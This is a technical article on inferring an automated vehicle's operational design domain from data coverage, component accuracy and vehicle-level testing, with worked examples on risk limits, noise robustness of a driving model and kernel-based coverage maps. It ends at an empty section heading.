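# Inferring an automated vehicle's operating domain from where its learned models perform reliably

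## What an operating domain is and what it means to infer one

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the set of operating conditions under which an automated driving system is specifically designed to function. These conditions include weather, geography, time of day and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. An ODD can be very small. In one of SAE International's examples, an automated truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, and its ODD consists of the port and the roads on that route, in daylight.

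Manufacturers normally specify the operating domain first and then test the vehicle against it. In a smaller line of work, engineers infer the domain instead. They use test results, recorded driving data, or the model's own uncertainty to work out the operating conditions in which the system performs reliably, and they propose those conditions as the domain.

### The domain and the road

The conditions in an ODD differ from those a vehicle will meet, which ISO 34503, the standard for specifying an ODD, defines separately (ISO, 2023). The target operational domain is the set of conditions to expect where an operator deploys the vehicle, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. If a robotaxi's ODD excludes snow but the robotaxi works in a city where it snows, snow is still part of its target domain. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will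 cover everything a target domain can produce, so it asks for an objective boundary between the ODD and the target domain, and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a companion to the ODD called the Operating Envelope Specification, a framework for measuring the environment in which a vehicle operates.

A change in conditions does not always take a vehicle out of its domain. SAE International describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the paint disappears for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map or the vehicle in front as a guide. It prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. Anyone who infers a domain from moment-by-moment measurements will therefore have to decide how long a bad condition must last before it counts as outside the domain.

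Perception, planning and fallback all affect where a vehicle's domain can end. Perception detects and classifies objects, lanes and signals from camera, radar and lidar data. Planning chooses a path and a speed, which the controls then carry out. Fallback begins when the system cannot continue because something has broken or the vehicle is leaving its ODD. It commonly ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as being stopped on the road shoulder. In a Level 3 system, a human must be ready to perform the fallback, while a Level 4 system reaches the minimal risk condition by itself. Leaving the domain need not end in a crash if the system detects the exit in time.

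### Two orders of work

Under ISO 34503, the developer first writes the ODD, then analyses it to produce test scenarios, and then chooses which behaviours to test in them, including undesired ones. Some scenarios lie inside the domain, some on its boundary and some outside, because the developer must also guard against use of the system outside that domain. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for automation and measuring systems, likewise treats the scenarios that a vehicle may encounter as dependent on its defined ODD. The developer uses the tests to evaluate a domain that has already been proposed, and can repair the vehicle or narrow the domain when the vehicle fails.

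Practice may be less orderly. The patent *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* describes the usual routine in its background section. A company picks an area for business reasons, maps it in high definition, runs some basic tests in simulation or on a closed course, briefs a safety driver and sends the vehicle out. Once it deems the road testing complete, it claims the entire area as the ODD, "regardless of the number of safety driver interventions". Patent applicants have an incentive to criticize existing practice, and the evidence here is their own reading of safety reports by GM, Ford and Waymo. The criticism still has merit, because if most of the interventions happened at one junction in the rain, claiming the whole area as the ODD ignores that information.

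The patent's alternative is test-then-specify. The company proposes a condition space, all the combinations of location, weather and other attributes that it would like to serve, and measures the system's performance across it. The portion where the risk stays under a set limit becomes the ODD, and new data can move its boundary later. The reversal is only partial, because someone must still choose the map, the range of weather and the limit. But where the measured boundary differs from the expected one, the company uses the measured one.

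Most real domains probably result from both specifying and testing, because a manufacturer that specifies first has usually seen its system drive, and one that tests first usually has a market in mind. SAE International says that ODD limits generally reflect the capability of the technology, and adds in a footnote that they may also reflect revenue potential and risk management.

Research groups came to the reversed order from different problems. Torfah and Seshia (2022), at Berkeley, wanted to learn an on-board monitor that predicts when a system is about to leave its domain (*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*). Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024), at a Fraunhofer institute and the Technical University of Munich, worked on domains that engineers can keep updating after deployment (*Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System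 Features*). In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) presented a method from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that builds a domain from previously collected data (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). Their real-world case is an aircraft application.

### Why learned components invite the reversal

The designer of a conventional component sets its limits. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) gives the example of a network link designed to carry 10 packets per second up to a stated level of interference. The engineer can specify that limit before anyone builds the link, and a test then confirms it or exposes a defect.

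Machine learning breaks this connection. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) write in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that a learning algorithm infers a function's intended behaviour from data, whereas engineers would otherwise have specified and programmed it. For example, a model that finds pedestrians in camera images has no code written for wet asphalt at dusk. Whether it misses a person there depends on its training images and how the network generalises from them, and its developers find out by testing it. They have no specification of its failures from which to derive the edge of the domain.

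An operating domain is harder to specify when conditions combine. Christensen and colleagues observe that the range of a single parameter can be quite clear to an expert, but the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand, particularly where weather is involved. A detector may work in rain and in darkness but fail in rain after dark. A table with one limit for rainfall and another for light level cannot express this, so it will either exclude conditions the detector can handle or include conditions it can't. Salvi and colleagues add that the possible contexts may be infinite in number, that nobody knows their effect on the system's requirements in advance, and that developers may update the learned components after release, after which the earlier domain describes a different system.

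This is a strong argument for measuring, but a weaker one for letting the measurements define the domain, because a developer could still define the domain first and then test learned components more rigorously. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* acknowledges that the ODD of a learning system may be hard to determine precisely upfront, yet maintains that any piece of software has an ODD based on its design. For proponents, the deciding factor is the harm from guessing the boundary wrong. A domain that is too wide exposes people to failures nobody anticipated, and one that is too narrow keeps a working vehicle off roads it could serve. In Salvi and colleagues' case study of a lane-change assistant, the domain ended up broader than before.

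However, testing is also limited, because it can reveal an unforeseen failure only in conditions that someone has tried, and testers can describe that failure only in terms of the attributes they recorded.

### Three regions under one name

People use "inferred domain" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from treating them as one.

In the most literal sense, an inferred operating domain is the region where the data lie. Christensen and colleagues place a mathematical function around each recorded operating point, and a new condition belongs to the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones. If someone has marked samples as outside the domain, the boundary moves away from them. The system's performance at these points affects the boundary only if the developers used it to decide which samples to mark.

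An aircraft example from Kaakai and colleagues shows how a learned model's domain can differ from both the specified domain of the component that contains it and the conditions of actual use. The component must work during take-off, at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train the model for those altitudes, so they restrict it to altitudes of zero and up, although nothing suggests that it would fail at lower ones. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the designers forgot about them, speeds in operation will reach perhaps Mach 0.5.

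Other work looks for a model's competence region, which is the set of inputs on which its error is expected to stay below a stated limit. The limit might be a rate of missed pedestrians or an error in the estimated distance to a lane line. The inputs are individual items such as camera images, while an ODD is made up of conditions such as "daylight, rain below a certain rate", each of which covers many different images, some easy and some hard. Turning a competence region into an operating domain therefore requires describing its inputs by attributes that a regulator or an operator can recognise, and that description will never match the region exactly.

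The remaining candidate is the region where the whole vehicle is safe. Torfah and Seshia define the ODD this way, as the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system's safety. Two other sources are close to this definition: Salvi and colleagues look for the conditions in which a driving feature satisfies its system requirements, and the patent bounds the expected loss from the system's failures. Safety at this level depends on the accuracy of each model, but also on what the other sensors detect, speed and braking distance, the behaviour of other road users, and whether the fallback works.

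An imaginary campus shuttle can show how the regions differ. It drives at 15 km/h, detects pedestrians with a camera model, and has a separate lidar brake that stops it for anything solid in its path. Its developers have recorded many trips in low evening sun and in heavy rain. The camera model misses people against the sun's glare, so low sun lies outside its competence region, but the lidar brake still stops the shuttle safely. In heavy rain the camera model does well, but the planner assumes the braking distance of a dry road, so the shuttle stops too late. The developers have no recordings of snow, which the shuttle might handle badly or well.

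Three teams could study the same vehicle and infer three different operating domains. All three would include ordinary dry daylight. The team that maps the data would also include low sun and rain. The team that measures the camera model would include rain but not low sun, and the team that measures the vehicle would include low sun but not rain. None of them could vouch for snow, though only the first team's domain would have a boundary that reflects this by construction.

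Anyone judging an inferred domain should therefore establish which of these regions the developers estimated before looking at any statistics. A map of the data is evidence that the system has encountered such conditions before, while measured accuracy is evidence about a component. Only evidence about the vehicle bears directly on whether it can drive there safely. That evidence is the hardest to collect because the entire system must run, in simulation or on the road, and because a mature system rarely fails seriously.

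### Intent and capability

The main objection to inferring an ODD applies to all three regions. Saying that a system is "designed to function" in certain conditions describes what its designers intended, which test results do not show.

Industry documents give the objection some support. Best-practice guidance from AVSC, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, says that the manufacturer defines the ODD based on technology, use case and business model, and that the ODD is part of the product's overall design. Ryan Mut, of DLR's Institute for AI Safety and Security, separates the two ideas. He uses "system capability" for the set of scenarios in which a system functions safely, which the developer determines, and "ODD" for a set of safe scenarios under the control of a third party. In his example, the capability covers braking forces up to 3 kN, while the ODD covers them only up to 2 kN. AVSC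 and Mut disagree about who should set the ODD, but both treat it as a choice someone makes.

The wording of ISO 34503 leaves more room for inference. Its scope refers to conditions within which a system "is designed to function", while its introduction refers to conditions within which the system can perform the driving task safely. The introduction's phrase is a claim about capability, which test results can support or refute. On that reading, an inferred domain has a legitimate but limited role as evidence of what the system can do. A manufacturer or an authority may adopt all or part of it as the domain it is prepared to take responsibility for. In Mut's illustration, tests could establish the 3 kN figure, but someone would still have to choose 2 kN.

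## Choosing the performance measure, the limit and the conditions

Developers settle much of an inferred domain before anyone analyses a test result, by choosing what to measure, how poor a result to accept, and which attributes of the conditions to record. The campus shuttle got three different domains because three teams measured different things. Even if they had used the same measure, their domains could still have differed if they had set different limits, or if some teams had recorded rain but not the angle of the sun.

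### From missed detections to collisions

The easiest measure to compute is the error on a single frame, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector misses in labelled images. Developers can use recordings, and a few hours of video contain thousands of frames, so there may be enough data even for rain at dusk. This measure also shows which component is at fault.

A plain count of misses, however, gives the same weight to a missed pedestrian on the far pavement and one stepping into the lane. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misses from unsafe ones, and scores a detector only on visible objects that significantly affect the planned motion. Scoring by safety can change how results rank. In the 3D detection and tracking results of *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the case with the highest safety score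 (0.58) has a mean average precision (the usual accuracy score for detectors) of only 0.22. The case with the highest mean average precision (0.37) has a safety score of 0.47.

Even a good perception score gives little information about when errors occur. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames over ten seconds. The frame error is the same whether the detector misses scattered single frames, which tracking software can bridge, or loses the person for one whole second as the vehicle approaches.

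Trajectory error also reflects planning. It is the distance between the system's planned path and the path a human driver took in the recording. It is usually measured in an open-loop test, where the plan never moves the vehicle and the next frame always comes from the human's drive. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle, usually simulated, follows its plan and must continue from wherever it ends up.

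Open-loop trajectory error is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven driving models and found no significant correlation between trajectory error and closed-loop score (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). A composite open-loop score that penalises collisions and leaving the road correlated much more strongly with closed-loop score (0.90 across eight models). *DriveE2E* (2025) reports some agreement between trajectory error and closed-loop driving, in that the model with the largest error also drove worst, although the model with the smallest error did not drive best.

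These comparisons rank different models, but inferring a domain requires knowing where one model fails. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the model VaVAM drove through simulated scenes and its plans were compared with the human path. The median distance between them was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes the model completed. A domain defined by a limit on trajectory error could therefore have included the crashes and excluded the successful drives.

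*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether leading models can turn at a junction, suggests part of the reason. When four of the models planned a turn from a single recorded frame (open loop), 86–95% of the plans succeeded. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9–68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. A recorded frame always lies on the human's path, so the open-loop test never puts a model in a position created by its own mistakes. For three models, rotating the car by just 4° at the junction entry, in the direction that hurt that model most, made the model fail about a fifth to a third of the turns it had otherwise passed.

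Collisions are closest to the harm that a domain should prevent, but they are rare, and closed-loop test results depend on the simulator. Gao and colleagues found that the model Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% of turns in one simulator and 28% and 42% in two others. One of these simulators, HUGSIM, adds scripted vehicles to most of its scenes, and some of these vehicles steer at the car. A replay of the human's drive, which cannot react to them, scores 0.88 without the scripted vehicles and 0.15 with them. A domain drawn from this score would mostly reflect where the scripted vehicles are aggressive.

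A sensible compromise is to draw the boundary using a closed-loop measure that includes both collisions and near misses, and to use component errors to explain what went wrong. If only a component measure is practical, developers should first check that it tracks vehicle-level outcomes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes this check by comparing its detection score with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation.

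### A limit on the worst route

A limit on error rate ignores how often the vehicle meets an object and how bad a failure would be. The Huawei patent *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* includes both. It calculates the risk of a route by summing over the types of object on it:

Risk = Σᵢ (severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × likelihood of failureᵢ)

Severity is the expected loss, usually measured in money, if the system reacts wrongly to an object of type *i*. Exposure reflects how often the vehicle meets such objects on the route, and the likelihood of failure comes from testing. The developer calculates the risk of each route under each environmental condition and admits a combination to the domain only if its own risk is below a set limit, regardless of the average across the domain.

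Take an invented vehicle with one motorway route and one town route, and count exposure as encounters per trip.

| Route and object | Severity | Encounters per trip | Chance of failure per encounter | Expected loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, lorries | $200,000 | 50 | 1 in 10 million | $1.00 |
| Motorway, pedestrians | $2,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | $0.02 |
| Town, lorries | $200,000 | 5 | 1 in 10 million | $0.10 |
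| Town, pedestrians | $2,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 1 million | $40.00 |

The motorway route has a risk of $1.02 per trip and the town route has a risk of $40.10. With a limit of $25 per trip, the domain includes the motorway route but not the town route, even though their average risk ($20.56) is below the limit. With the same test results, a $50 limit would include both routes and a $1 limit would exclude both.

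The formula can also approve a route on which the vehicle handles a rare hazard poorly. If the vehicle failed to react to one pedestrian in a thousand, the motorway's risk would rise only to $21 and the route would still pass. The patent presents this as a benefit, since a system that is poor at detecting pedestrians could still serve divided highways. But someone standing beside a broken-down car would face a one-in-a-thousand chance that the vehicle would not react to them. A developer who objects to this needs a second limit, on failures per encounter, that applies however rare the encounters are.

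The patent takes severity from insurance payouts or from business strategy, but payouts may not match the harm people suffered. A route's risk is the sum of its segments' risks, so several acceptable segments can add up to an unacceptable route. A limit per trip is therefore stricter on long trips than a limit per kilometre.

The developer must also decide which part of the system the limit applies to. The patent allows separate limits for localization (working out where the vehicle is), perception and planning; one limit on their sum; or one limit on the whole system's risk. Separate limits show which module shrank the domain. However, according to the patent, the modules' failures may depend on one another and combine non-linearly. Only a limit on the whole system's risk accounts for this.

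### Which conditions to record

The patent suggests environmental attributes with units and ranges, such as illumination from 0.01 to 120,000 lux and precipitation from 0.1 to 200 mm per hour. Units matter because "heavy rain" means different things to different testers. Knowing which attributes to include is harder than giving them units and ranges.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive the list of conditions from hazards. Their example is a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian. They work backwards from this hazard through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it, and ask which conditions affect each event. Detecting the pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, illumination and the angle of the sun, while braking depends on whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered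 in gravel. They then set bounds for each condition. For example, rain is heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst class of fog has visibility below 60 m.

This gives a stated reason for including each attribute, but it doesn't reveal conditions whose danger nobody imagined. Adding every conceivable attribute wouldn't solve this, because even five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations, most of which would get few tests or none.

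Developers should also write down how they expect each attribute to affect performance. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their bounds by learning rules from simulation runs. For speeds above 57 km/h in heavy rain, one pair of rules places visibility up to about 2,600 m inside the domain and better visibility outside it. If visibility is measured in the units given in their attribute list, these rules imply that clearer air makes the car less safe. The cause could be too few runs, or another condition that happened to vary with visibility. A team that had recorded the expected direction would know to investigate before adopting the rules.

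Some developers remove conditions before testing. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024) identify unsafe areas and exclude them first, which saves testing effort. This is reasonable if the developer labels those exclusions as judgements, because nobody will have measured the system's performance there.

### One noise limit or several

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study by two NVIDIA engineers, shows how much these choices can matter. The engineers asked how much image noise an ODD should allow for Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's driving model, which has 10 billion parameters and openly available weights. From camera images, the model plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, for instance that it is slowing because the car ahead is braking.

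They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with four levels of random pixel noise (standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 and 70), a darker and a brighter image, and two densities of synthetic fog. These eight perturbations produced 15,968 runs. Their performance measure was the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, and their limit allowed this error to grow by less than 15% over its value on clean images.

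Across all the clips, the highest noise level that met the limit was 50. When each driving scenario was judged separately by the same rule, four of the six scenarios with at least 30 clips met the limit even at 70.

| Scenario | Clips | Error on clean images | Highest passing noise (95% interval) | High-severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
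| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit of 50 is needlessly strict for four scenarios. The idea is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. They estimated intervals for the scenario limits by bootstrap (redrawing the clips at random many times and recalculating), and every interval contains both 50 and 70. The limit reached 70 in only 56% of the redraws for stop signals and 58% for intersections. It did so in 97.5% for right turns, but that result rests on just 40 clips, in which the error fell as noise rose. The single limit is also uncertain. Across the clips with a scenario label, the mean error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, half a centimetre above the allowed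 2.209 m, so a slightly smaller error would have raised the limit from 50 to 70.

The percentage budget also allows more extra error in scenarios where the model is already inaccurate. It allows about 20 cm for lane keeping and about 47 cm for right turns. The three scenarios with the largest errors on clean images all received the higher noise limit. Under a fixed error limit of 2 m, those three would fail even without noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried budgets of 10% and 20% and still found a gap between the single noise limit and the separate ones, but these budgets also allow more extra error where the model is already inaccurate.

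An average can also be too lenient. Nudging around an obstacle met the limit only up to a noise level of 30, though this result is weak evidence because it comes from seven clips. An average that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict, and the patent's worst-route rule is meant to prevent this error.

The last column of the table covers how far plans moved once something changed. In 5,443 runs the perturbation altered the model's written explanation, and the new plan differed from the clean one by 21.8 m on average, against 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. These distances are totals over the plan's 64 points, so the car was not 21.8 m off course. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted the changed runs into six bands by distance and called the top two high-severity. Those two bands held 11.8% of the changed runs at stop signals and 2.9% of those in lane keeping, even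 though stop signals had the looser noise limit. At a stop signal the model either stops or goes, so a rare change of decision moves the whole path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that an ODD state both a noise limit and a high-severity share for each scenario.

That is a good reason not to rely on a mean, but the shares pool all eight perturbations, including fog and lighting, so they do not describe what happens at a noise level of 70. They also exclude runs where the explanation stayed the same. High-severity cases make up roughly 29 in a thousand of all perturbed runs for stop signals and 8 in a thousand for lane keeping, which is still a large difference. Because the distance is measured from the model's own plan on clean input, a large change could be either a correction or a mistake.

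The mean also hides large changes elsewhere in the same data. *Lost in Fog* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that dense synthetic fog raised the average error only from 2.00 m to 2.09 m, though 47% of plans moved by more than 5 m in total. The 15% rule would place dense fog inside the domain. The two papers also give different sources for the scenario labels. The earlier one takes them from the model's explanations of clean images and the later one from the dataset's metadata, yet the main categories have identical counts. If the labels came from the model, the groups reflect its interpretation of each scene, and an operator could not assign a road to a group independently of the model.

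These results do not establish where a vehicle can drive safely. Pixel noise is a laboratory stand-in for real driving conditions, and weather forecasts do not report σ. The test was open-loop, so a small average error does not show that the model would have driven safely, and the study did not record collisions or near misses. Because testing stopped at 70, the four higher limits show only that the model passed the hardest test it faced. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the analysis exploratory and the 15% budget arbitrary.

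### What to write down before testing

In a useful record for the campus shuttle, the team would first define the measure as how often the complete shuttle, tested in closed loop, touches a person or stops less than a metre from one. They would then set a limit of, say, one event in 10,000 encounters, explain where that number came from, and apply it to each combination of conditions separately. They would also state how much statistical confidence they require before a combination passes.

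The attributes might be rainfall, the sun's height and direction, road surface and speed. Each needs a unit, a range, a step size, an expected effect and a note on whether the shuttle can sense it while driving. The range should extend far enough for the shuttle to fail somewhere. If the shuttle never fails, the team should report the end of the range as the limit of what it tested.

The record should specify the simulator and software versions, which runs the team may discard, and who makes that decision. It should also state that any combination of conditions with too few tests is outside the domain. It should be dated before the first test, because a team that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose one that produces the domain it wanted.

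## Mapping the conditions that the data cover

Once developers have chosen their attributes, each recorded moment of driving becomes a point in condition space, with coordinates such as rainfall, light level and speed. The simplest way to infer a domain is to draw a boundary around these points, which developers can do before they have any test results.

### Boxes and hulls

The crudest enclosure is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each attribute and includes every combination in between. Chemists use the same kind of box for the data behind models that predict a compound's properties from its structure. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* notes that the box cannot identify empty regions and ignores correlation between attributes. If the campus shuttle has driven in rain by day and in dry weather at night,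 the box also includes rain at night, which appears in none of the shuttle's recordings. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a flight envelope, an irregular hexagon of permitted altitudes and speeds. A box around it would include corners where flying is usually dangerous.

A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. It can follow a correlation, so if heavy rain always comes with low light in the data, the hull leaves out heavy rain in bright light. But it includes everything on a straight line between two recorded points. If a shuttle has recordings only from hard frost and mild weather, the hull still includes temperatures around zero, where wet roads can ice over.

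Christensen and colleagues measured the problem on artificial regions, using 1,000 points from each. They scored the overlap between the true and estimated regions, where 1 is a perfect match. On two separate discs the hull scored 0.488 and their own method 0.855, and on a banana shape the scores were 0.338 and 0.775. But on a ring the hull did slightly better (0.898 against 0.892), because the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc. An estimate can therefore score well even if it fills in a hole, and in a vehicle's domain that hole may contain the dangerous conditions.

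One-class estimators learn a region from examples of its inside alone, and most can follow more complicated shapes:

- A kernel density estimate places a small hump on every point, adds the humps together and keeps the area where the total is high.
- A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a few bell-shaped clusters.
- A nearest-neighbour method includes a condition if the recorded points closest to it are near enough.
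- A one-class support vector machine fits a boundary around most of the points and leaves a small share outside.
- An isolation forest cuts the space at random and treats points that few cuts can separate from the rest as outliers.

Christensen and colleagues developed their method at DLR for certification. The same records produce the same region in whatever order they arrive, and any recorded point marked as outside stays outside. In their comparison, the Gaussian mixture separated inside points from outside ones better than their method did on all five test shapes, though usually by a small margin. A team that only wants to see what its data cover could use an ordinary density estimate.

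### One kernel per recorded condition

The DLR method first sets some records aside for later and rescales the attributes to a common range. It then merges records that differ by less than the sensors' resolution. A shuttle waiting at a gate can log thousands of near-identical records, which would otherwise distort the typical spacing between points that the method relies on. In one test, duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free region to 0.685, and merging raised it to 0.936.

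Each remaining record becomes an anchor point at the centre of a Gaussian kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a condition *x* with attributes *k*, the local affinity to anchor *i* is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Each anchor's kernel width σ depends on the distance to its nearest neighbour. In dense parts of the data, σ approaches √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours, where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, this limit is about 2.6 times the median gap, enough to join neighbouring anchors into one region. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower kernel, so a single odd recording adds little to the domain.

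The method then combines the local affinities into one:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. The result is between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of nearby anchors.

In an invented example with temperature as the only attribute, the anchors are at −4°C and 4°C, and both kernels have a width of 4°C. Since 0°C is one width from each anchor, each local affinity there is exp(−½) = 0.607, and the combined affinity is 1 − (0.393 × 0.393) = 0.845. At 12°C the local affinities are 0.135 and 0.0003, which combine to 0.136. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 0°C and excludes 12°C, although the shuttle has driven at neither temperature.

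Suppose the developers know that the shuttle slides on ice and mark 0°C as outside the domain. The method repeatedly narrows whichever kernel contributes most at that point until the affinity there falls below a chosen cap. With a cap of 0.01, both widths must shrink from 4°C to about 1.2°C. Each kernel narrows on both sides, so the affinity at a harmless 6°C also drops, from 0.89 to 0.27, and 6°C is excluded too. The side effects are smaller with denser data. In Christensen and colleagues' tests with 1,000 anchors, the adjustment removed at most 5% of the valid held-out points that had previously passed.

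The last step replaces the arbitrary threshold of 0.5. The developers choose a maximum rate of false exclusions, for example 10%, and calculate the affinity of every held-out record. With 999 such records, the hundredth-lowest affinity becomes the threshold. This rule, a form of conformal calibration, gives a future record at most a 10% chance of falling outside the domain if it comes from the same conditions of use as the held-out records.

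The budget limits false exclusion, but there is no guaranteed limit on false inclusion. In a test with five attributes and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 included 86% of the points outside the true region because the tails of many kernels added up. Calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6% of outside points across three test shapes, one of them five-dimensional. A road domain may easily have more than five attributes, so reviewers of such a map should ask how the developers set the threshold.

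### Two collision-avoidance systems

Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on preliminary versions of two parts of ACAS X, a next-generation system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The vertical part bases its advice on the height difference between the two aircraft, its own aircraft's climb rate, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The horizontal part uses seven attributes, including range, bearing and both aircraft's speeds. Each part had a known ODD, defined by simple ranges such as a height difference of up to 3,000 feet, so the researchers could check the inferred domain against it.

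The evaluation used a million test points for each system. Half were spread evenly over ranges slightly wider than the known ones, and half lay close to recorded states. Precision is the share of points in the inferred domain that also belong to the known ODD, and recall is the share of points in the known ODD that the inferred domain includes.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
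| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold for a 10% budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |

The high precision is less impressive because the researchers built the dataset from the operating ranges that define the known ODD. The kernels could therefore make few mistakes except just beyond the ODD's edges. A simple table of ranges might have matched these two ODDs just as well.

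Recall of 0.592 is consistent with a budget that excludes only 10%, because recall also counts the parts of the known ODD that no recorded aircraft visited. The budget applies only to states that aircraft encounter, weighted by how often they encounter them. Suppose an ODD is divided into 100 equal patches, and recorded trips are spread evenly over 60 of them. A map that leaves out six of those 60 excludes 10% of trips but covers only 54% of the ODD.

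The last row of the table shows how much of the loss comes from the threshold. Lowering the threshold almost to zero raises the vertical system's recall by only four percentage points, so most of the missing area is unvisited. It raises the horizontal system's recall by 19 points, so the 10% budget removes a good deal of area that the kernels reach.

More data of the same kind would not have filled the gaps. Recall at the lowest threshold changed by no more than 0.001 when only 5,000 of the 622,110 vertical states served as anchors.

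The way developers encode attributes also affects the map. The horizontal system's kernels treat bearings of −179° and 179° as far apart, although they differ by two degrees. A road team that recorded the sun's direction in degrees would have the same problem. The method also places the previous advice on a number line. This would be hard to justify for attributes like road type, because category 3 is not necessarily closer to category 2 than to category 1.

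Another experiment on the vertical system tested whether the method could leave a hole in the domain. The researchers excluded states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach, then built the domain from 20,000 of the remaining states. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from the excluded region, and the kernels included 4.2%. When the researchers also supplied the region's 62,192 recorded states as examples of points outside the domain, the kernels' figure fell to 0.55%.

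This is good evidence against using a hull. The improvement from 4.2% to 0.55% has less practical value, because it required thousands of examples from a region the researchers had already defined with two limits. A developer who can define a dangerous region that simply can exclude it with a written rule. The method offers no guarantee for dangerous regions that nobody has marked.

### Dense data and safe operation

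Christensen and colleagues state the method's most important limit, which is that the region reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The domain therefore includes any dangerous conditions in the records and leaves out safe conditions that are missing from them. For example, each additional trip on which the shuttle stopped too late in heavy rain would strengthen the case for including heavy rain.

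Collecting more data cannot solve this. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the inferred region converges on the region the data came from as the number of records grows. If a fleet drives only in conditions its operator already allows, the map will converge on those conditions.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Christensen and colleagues describe affinity as a measure of proximity to "known safe conditions", which is true only if someone has established that the recorded conditions were safe. Chemistry has a similar ambiguity. *Mixture‐Quantitative Structure–Property Relationship Approaches for Jet Fuel‐Component Blends* defines a model's applicability domain as the region where its predictions can be considered reliable, but several of the techniques it lists for finding that region rely on the range, distance or density of the data. Having plenty of similar data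 is weak evidence that a model works, although a lack of such data is a good reason to distrust it.

The map can also misstate which conditions the data cover. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that seem to lie inside a domain only because the domain's description lacks an attribute. If the shuttle's developers record rainfall but not road temperature, rain on a frozen road looks the same in the data as summer rain. "Inliers" are data that an error, such as a mix-up of units, has placed inside the domain, and they are hard to tell from valid data. In the kernel method, an inlier could become an anchor and extend the domain around a condition that never occurred.

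Even so, a coverage map is useful for planning and review. The shuttle team could see that it has no recordings near freezing and schedule some, or add tests where affinity is low. A reviewer could compare the map with an ODD written by experts and ask what evidence supports the parts that no data cover. Christensen and colleagues link such uses to data-quality and verification objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, but say that the method alone does not satisfy those objectives. On board, low affinity could also signal that the vehicle is entering unfamiliar conditions.

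### Modelling how often conditions occur

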